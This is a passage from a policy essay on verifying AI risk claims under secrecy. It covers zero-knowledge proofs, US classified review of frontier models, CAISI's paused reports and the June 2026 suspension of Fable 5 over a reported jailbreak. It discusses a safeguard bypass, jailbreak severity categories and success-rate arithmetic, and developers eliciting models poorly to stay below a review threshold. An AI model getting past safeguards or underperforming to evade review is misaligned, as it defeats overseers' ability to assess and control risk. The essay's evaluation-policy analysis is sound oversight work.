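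In the April discussion, the consultant Marin Ivezic defended the proof as the responsible approach. By June, in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Ivezic agreed with Gidney that researchers should publish openly, because security teams could use Schrottenloher's figures with confidence. The checking program is still in use, although the secret it was meant to protect is out. According to EtherWorld, a public competition to improve the circuits uses the program to judge entries, and contestants soon beat Google's circuit.

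### The HAWK attack

Anthropic took a more open approach in July 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in the field, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method of making digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

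The attack roughly halves the effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a target, the expected work falls from 2^64 operations to 2^38. For the two full-size versions, it falls from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, according to The Hacker News (2026), so both remain impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners. On 28 July it announced the result on NIST's public mailing list and published a paper with the full method, along with code that breaks HAWK-256 in about four hours on a large server. The code blocks attacks on the full-size versions, but this protects little because the paper explains the method and the larger attacks are infeasible anyway.

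It could be open because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. NIST publishes candidates so that people can find their flaws before anyone depends on them. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because making it secure again would have made it too inefficient to compete.

Secrecy would also have made the result less useful. From a zero-knowledge proof, the designers would have learned that HAWK-256 keys could be broken, but not whether they could repair the scheme or whether similar schemes were at risk. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), the open paper, gives partial answers to both questions. It identifies variants that the attack does not work on and reports that the method does not carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme.

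Secrecy would not have lasted either. Two Dutch researchers had already come close to the attack, and a human reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

Anthropic followed a similar procedure in November with a more sensitive result, a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two post-quantum standards already in use. It sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published four papers on 30 November with computer-checked proofs of 132 main statements, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, released an assessment the same day. Several members had received the results two weeks earlier.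 CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than the best known attacks, which are far from practical. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

All these results were safe to publish because no one could use them against a working system. Anthropic has asked what researchers should do if a model finds an immediately usable attack, and says the answer needs input from academia, government and industry. A zero-knowledge proof would be more valuable in that situation than it was for Google, although the risk of rediscovery would be just as great.

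### What carries over to AI

A zero-knowledge proof requires a program that can check whether the secret object is what its owner claims. Some evidence about AI systems meets this condition. For example, if a model writes an attack on a piece of software, a checking program can run the software on the secret attack and confirm that the attacker gains control. According to Babbush and colleagues, researchers had tried such proofs on known flaws before Google applied the method to a new result. Such proofs could have shown that the flaws behind Anthropic's April hashes were real. But attackers would also have learned that particular programs contained exploitable flaws, unless the proof concealed which programs they were.

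Other results are harder to check even when everything is public. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack would take far too long to run. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts it with the HAWK attack, whose code anyone can run to see whether it recovers a key. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES method was correct. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the claim people care about.

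The claim that a model would help a novice make a weapon is even harder for a program to check. In the invented uplift study described earlier, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the biology graduates' pass rates follow from a secret file of grades, but not that the graduates existed, that the graders were competent, or that the harmless procedure was a good substitute for the dangerous one. Legislators would still need an outside reviewer to check those things.

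Zero-knowledge proofs are more promising for test scores, at least when a program can grade the answers. A developer could commit to its model's parameters and prove that this model achieved a given score without revealing the parameters. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes such a system. In principle, the questions could stay secret too. But the proof would not show how well the engineers had elicited the model's abilities, or whether the company later sold the same model.

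Generating the proof also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to prove every arithmetic step, and a large model performs billions of them for each word. Qu, Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system, zkGPT, could prove one run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than an earlier system. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the 2024 system zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes per run. At that rate, proving a 200-question test with one run per question would take about 50 hours.

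The leading models are probably much larger than that, and their most worrying abilities often appear only over long tasks. Claude produced about a billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, while developing the AES attack. Proving every step of such a run would take far more computation than the run itself. Secure enclaves, which use hardware to attest to which program ran, need much less computation but require trust in the chip's maker.

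## Classified review of frontier models in the United States

People have to judge evidence that no program can check. In a classified review, the reviewers work for the government or have its permission to see the evidence, and they can go to prison for revealing it. In June 2026 the United States began setting up such a review for AI models with advanced hacking abilities.

### How classified evidence reaches decision makers

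US officials can classify a document as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much its release would damage national security. To read it, a person needs a *clearance*, which requires a background investigation and a signed agreement to keep secrets. They also need a *need to know*, which means that their job requires this particular document, so an analyst with a top secret clearance still can't browse another programme's files. People read the most sensitive documents in secure rooms, where they can't bring their phones and usually have to leave their notes behind.

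Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. Agencies mostly brief the House and Senate intelligence committees, and the president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight members: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees. A senator who hears a technical claim in a briefing can't check it with an independent computer scientist, and may have no aide cleared to discuss it.

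People without access to a classified review depend on an unclassified summary, if an agency writes one. The agency has to remove secrets such as informants' names, but it can also remove doubts and disagreements without readers knowing. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, but people without access can rarely tell whether officials have obeyed.

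### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as President George W. Bush sought authority for a war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, in which US intelligence agencies set out their joint judgement and any dissents. The agencies finished the classified estimate, about 90 pages long, on 1 October. The CIA released a much shorter public version, known as the white paper, on 4 October. Congress authorised the war a week later.

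The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in July 2004, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Iraq still had weapons programmes | "We judge that" it did | It did, stated as fact |
| Stocks of chemical weapons | An estimate, with a warning that the agencies had little specific information | An estimate without the warning |
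| Aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium; the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed | "Some" specialists disagreed |
| Small unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence disputed that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of this dissent |
| Delivery of biological weapons | A list of possible methods | The same list, with an added reference to attacks on the United States |

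The committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing the caveats. Leaving out the names also mattered, because the Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment, and its doubts about the tubes deserved more weight than the word "some" suggested. Naming the department would not have exposed an informant or a method of spying.

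Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002 and voted against the war, later wrote that secrecy rules had kept him from telling the public what the white paper left out.

The committee found that most of the major judgements in the classified version were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. Reading that version would not have revealed this. A faithful public summary would have shown that experts disagreed, but not that the majority was wrong. Outsiders could compare the two versions only after the White House declassified the main judgements in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

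### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

Agencies must set up a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

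The second is a voluntary framework for developers, with three parts.

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

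Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could release a model to the public a day after the partners got it, or months later.

| Item | Government reviewers | Developer taking part | Trusted partner | Public |
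|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Threshold | Yes | "As appropriate" | Not specified | No |
| A model's assessment | Yes | "As appropriate" | Not specified | No |
| The model itself | For up to 30 days before partners | Its own | Before general release | After release, if the developer releases it |
| The framework's rules | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not as of October 2026 |

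The order covers only hacking, so the biology tests described earlier fall outside it. It explicitly creates no mandatory licence, and it provides no new money to carry out its provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the threshold leaves out too many models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

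As with the H5N1 viruses, officials review a dangerous model after it has been built. They can influence who gets it and with what safeguards, but somebody could already steal it.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went over the framework on 4 August with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Also on 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would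 see the details.

The order requires officials to classify the testing process but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". That is true, but it doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The secrecy also affects competition, because a company that has read the rules can plan its training, security and release dates around them, while one that hasn't may discover late that its model is covered.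 Most developers of open-source models were left to guess, although Axios reported that such models were discussed at the August meetings.

Allied governments have a similar problem, because they don't know whether they can qualify as trusted partners or whether a participating developer may still share a model with them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The framework's status in early December is uncertain.

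### The pause in CAISI's reports

The government already had a testing unit that published some of its work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department's NIST. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

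On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

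Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

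On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the specific reasons for blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked about test results on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, which had reportedly disappeared from CAISI's latest assessments. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to run these tests and, as appropriate, publish the results. Security is a weak explanation for this omission, since learning that a chatbot avoids a political subject doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

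### What CAISI has published since July

The pause had at least one exception, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a detailed report on a Chinese open-weight model. It is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it at least nine days after the date on its cover. It has chapters on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards, but none on censorship or propaganda, which fits Khanna's complaint.

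On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Another assessment covered GLM-5.3, also a Chinese model, after its release in August. NIST has also issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, as well as the draft on uplift studies.

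All three assessments since July are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. These comparisons can still be informative. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives scores for named models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks.

| Model | Country | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | 57.2% |
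| GPT-5.5 | United States | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21.4% |

CAISI presents such figures as evidence of an American lead, but they are also evidence that American models are better at building attacks. The score for Mythos Preview is the sort of capability evidence that an official might want to withhold from a report about that model. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment is less specific, giving only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which reached step 28.5 of the simulated 32-step company attack, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. This might reflect new caution about naming models, or just the shorter format of a preliminary report.

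Outsiders can check the results for Chinese models fairly well. ExploitBench is public and anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a group with enough hardware can repeat the test. GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% in the first report and 24% in the second, a small difference that could come from the test settings. The American results are harder to repeat because CAISI tested those models with some of the developers' safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't do.

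The focus on China also began before the pause. Both CAISI reports that Budd cited were about DeepSeek, a Chinese company. However, the centre's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly published tests of two American models in late 2024. The June instruction may therefore have done more to block future reports on American models than to end a regular series of them.

The July and August assessments show that the Associated Press was too broad in November when it reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A more serious concern is the centre's independence. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think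 the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It lost two directors between April and July and still had no permanent one in November.

The centre also has a new name, CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

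### Senator Warner's account of a classified test

The public heard about a classified test on 11 June, two days after the Journal's story, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, spoke at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

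An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a different account, which KIRO 7 carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and that within hours it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems. This did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

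The claim had meanwhile spread online with the words "NSA confirms", although the agency had not confirmed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Warner was recounting a private briefing in order to argue for faster testing of models before release.

The two accounts could differ greatly. Suppose a model examines 20 systems, finds flaws in 18 (90%) and breaks into 3 (15%). Someone who heard the 90% figure in a briefing, and couldn't take notes away, could easily repeat it as "broke into almost all".

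Outsiders can't tell whether that is what happened. Rudd may have spoken loosely, or Warner may have misremembered. Warner may also have been right, since the official had a reason to make the government's networks sound safer than they were. The official didn't say how many systems had flaws or whether the model later exploited any of them. A legislator without access can safely conclude only what Warner and the official agree on, which is that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some sensitive systems.

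A short unclassified statement could have settled much of this without identifying a system or a flaw. It would need to give roughly what share of the systems the model got into, whether it started with access to the network, and whether anyone was defending them. The Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI shows that this is possible. It reports that the model completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, starting inside the network, with no active defenders and a route that the designers had deliberately left for the attack.

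### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little in public to defend their decisions, but there are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. If the tests use unfixed flaws, publishing the tests would also reveal those flaws to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores less meaningful.

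If the threshold is precise and public, a developer that wants to avoid review could stop improving a model's hacking score just below it, or test the model with poor elicitation so that it appears to be below. Naming each model that passes the threshold would create an attention hazard, because criminals would learn which models are most worth stealing or jailbreaking.

Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to take part. The review is voluntary, and a developer might not hand over an unreleased model if its rivals could learn how it works. That is a reason to protect the model and the test results, but it hardly applies to the procedural rules, such as when the 30 days start or who chooses the trusted partners.

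### What the critics propose

Several critics would keep the tests secret but publish the rules governing them. De Mooy (2026) offers the most detailed proposal in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle.

De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of ability that determine whether a model is covered, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides. The precedent is export control. For decades the US government published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified.

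The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability has to be tested, unlike the length of a key, which anyone can measure. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model. An earlier federal policy set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. De Mooy would use such a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, since later training can greatly change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. The government could also describe a category in words, such as "builds working attacks on up-to-date browsers without human help". A developer could then predict roughly whether its model was covered without seeing the government's test questions.

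The second part of the proposal is a time limit. "Up to 30 days" means little without clear rules for when the period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it ends. De Mooy points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which spent two weeks in a restricted release this summer without any such public rules. Under the proposal, the developer could release the model after a maximum period unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This would give the agency a reason to work quickly, but a dangerous model could be released if the review took too long. That risk already exists because the order creates no power to block a release. The government would still have to use another law, as it did in June when it used export controls to halt access to two Anthropic models.

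The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on who judges the models. The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes involving federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The centres would be much more independent of developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of them. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to embarrass their sponsor.

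The same paper recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations already have early access to advanced models through arrangements with secret criteria. Early access is a commercial advantage as well as a security measure, since a bank that has it can find its own flaws before a competitor does.

Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for legislators. De Mooy would require summaries and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The government would also have to announce any restriction on a model promptly and give a reason. Agencies that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end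 the programme unless Congress renewed it.

Such figures would reveal almost nothing about how to attack a computer, but they would help readers interpret a company's statement that its model had completed the review. If every model completes the review, whether safe or dangerous, the statement is no evidence of safety. If the government had restricted 3 of 20 models, readers would know that the reviewers sometimes object. They still wouldn't know whether those were the right three, so the summaries to Congress would need to include dissents and doubts as well as totals.

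Finally, De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority. They would receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security. Developers have no such right under the current order, which, according to the White House text, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

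## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and in response the company switched both off for everyone. Officials acted at least partly on a report that users could get past the safeguards on one of the models. Anthropic said the government had described its evidence only orally, and the public had even less information. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that agencies could not yet have begun the classified tests called for by Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the ban.

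### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. These included *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government and Britain's AISI had both tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

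On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. Senior officials met on Friday morning and then spoke by phone with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026).

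The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers. It explained this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded losing access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

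Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spent hours that weekend on calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown.

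Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

### How the warning reached the White House

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the channel. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials during an unrelated call, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent.

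Other reports differ. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and that at least five other companies also called. These versions could all be true, but nobody has published what the other companies said. Their calls would be much stronger evidence if they had made independent discoveries than if they were calling about Amazon's.

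Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm about the company. But Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's account at a House hearing. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He did not describe any test or its result.

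Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence. Kessler said that, unlike licence decisions, such letters don't require sign-off from other departments. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Amazon's report does not appear to be public. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by the security chief of Amazon Web Services, praises the new safeguards without describing what was wrong with the old ones.

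### The dispute over the evidence

Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the National Security Agency on Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic itself had called such abilities too dangerous for general release, and officials were baffled that the company would not take the model down to address a known weakness. One source told Axios that the government would not have acted if the company had "moved to fix or pause access".

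Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing models.

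The two sides also disagree about how the government treated the company.

| Unsettled point | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic failed to honour the new executive order | The government explicitly approved Fable 5's release |
| Friday's calls | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the controls were a last resort | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
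| Willingness to fix the fault | Amodei called the risk minor and refused | The company never refused to resolve it |
| Chinese access to Mythos | One reason for the order | Officials did not raise it in the talks about Fable 5 |

The timing fits parts of both accounts of Friday. Anthropic's side says the deadline was given in a 1 pm call, so it would have expired at 2:30. Lutnick's letter arrived nearly three hours later, which left time for the long conversations that officials describe. But even by the officials' account, Amodei asked for more time and information.

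Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" needs careful reading, because the company had read a report. Willison's copy of the company's statement from that evening includes the words "We have reviewed the report", while the version now on Anthropic's site refers to "a report that we believe is the basis" of the directive. Anthropic apparently could not be sure that it had the same evidence as the government, or all of it.

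Anthropic's first account also omitted that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company disclosed this on 30 June, having earlier mentioned only that the model had found flaws. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the tests were fair, that is a good answer to concerns about the code, but readers of the first account would not have known to raise them.

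The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for suspending Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Suspected Chinese access explains that part of the order better. A person familiar with the matter called it a partial reason (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials suspected a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos had ties to China. They also report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

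In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain how these services would get the models or what they could do with them.

### What tests could have shown

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to rescind the order, but their support carries less weight if they hadn't read the report. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had, according to Techzine,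 though a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by Sy and Hudgins for PBS said that many experts had seen it. Reading a report also can't show whether a technique would work on other tasks.

A government institute with access to the models could have tested that without publishing the method. CAISI and AISI were the obvious candidates, since both governments had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But Lutnick's order, as worded, also barred the British institute from using the models unless Anthropic obtained a licence.

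Testers could have checked whether the jailbreak was narrow or general by trying it on a varied set of tasks that the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unlocks requests that are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. If the technique failed on all 60 randomly chosen dangerous tasks, testers could be 95% confident that it worked on fewer than about 5% of such tasks. They could publish that figure and keep the prompts secret. The result would not rule out a modified technique that worked more often.

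It was harder to establish how much the jailbreak added to what other models could already do. Anthropic showed that older models could find the same flaws, so the report did not demonstrate exceptional ability. But an easy test can't reveal it, and the same bypass might have worked on much harder targets. To measure the difference, testers needed problems that Mythos 5 could solve and older models mostly could not.

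Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 solves 10 out of 100 such problems and Mythos 5 solves 60. If Fable 5 with the bypass solves 12, the bypass gives an attacker almost nothing new. If it solves 55, the safeguards have practically failed. CAISI was well placed to run this comparison because it had tested American models with some safeguards off. Amazon, as a Glasswing partner, could perhaps have run it too.

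Someone also had to reproduce the jailbreak by running the prompts repeatedly from new accounts. The technique was reportedly simple, so a first attempt should have taken hours at most, and there was probably time for it on the Friday. The NSA may have done this, but officials said only that they had consulted the agency. The success rate matters because attackers can keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and each is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer's monitoring stops them first. Anthropic says that the few attempts that get past its new classifier produce information too vague to help an attacker.

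CAISI examined the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows of this finding only through Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI was testing. If the report is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards had alarmed officials, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

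Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. An institute could publish these scores without revealing the prompts. With such a scale, each side would have had to specify what it thought the jailbreak could do, though this would not have settled a disagreement about the facts.

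### Answering evidence one cannot see

Developers normally receive the details of a reported jailbreak because they have to fix the fault. Keeping the method from Anthropic would have protected nobody, since the company already had the unrestricted model. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, and within about two weeks the company had a new classifier. Anthropic says nobody mentioned a suspicion of Chinese access during the talks. If that is true, it could do much less about that suspicion. It also could not show that the government's evidence was mistaken without knowing what that evidence was.

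If officials believed that criminals could use Fable 5 to attack banks that weekend, urgency was a reasonable excuse for acting before writing everything down, because a temporary shutdown was easier to reverse than a successful attack. That excuse weakens with each day that passes. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluations behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified session if necessary.

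US courts can let the other side learn something about secret evidence without revealing all of it. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal trial can let prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury should have considered giving a charity such a summary, or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, before relying on it to freeze the charity's assets. The charity still lost because the court found that seeing more would not have changed the outcome. A cleared lawyer can challenge the government's reasoning but usually can't discuss the evidence with the client, so Anthropic would also have needed a cleared engineer to assess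 a jailbreak.

No court ruled on whether Anthropic was entitled to anything similar. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, the court also did not decide whether export law covers the use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether it does, because a user receives the model's answers but not its parameters or code.

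## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews
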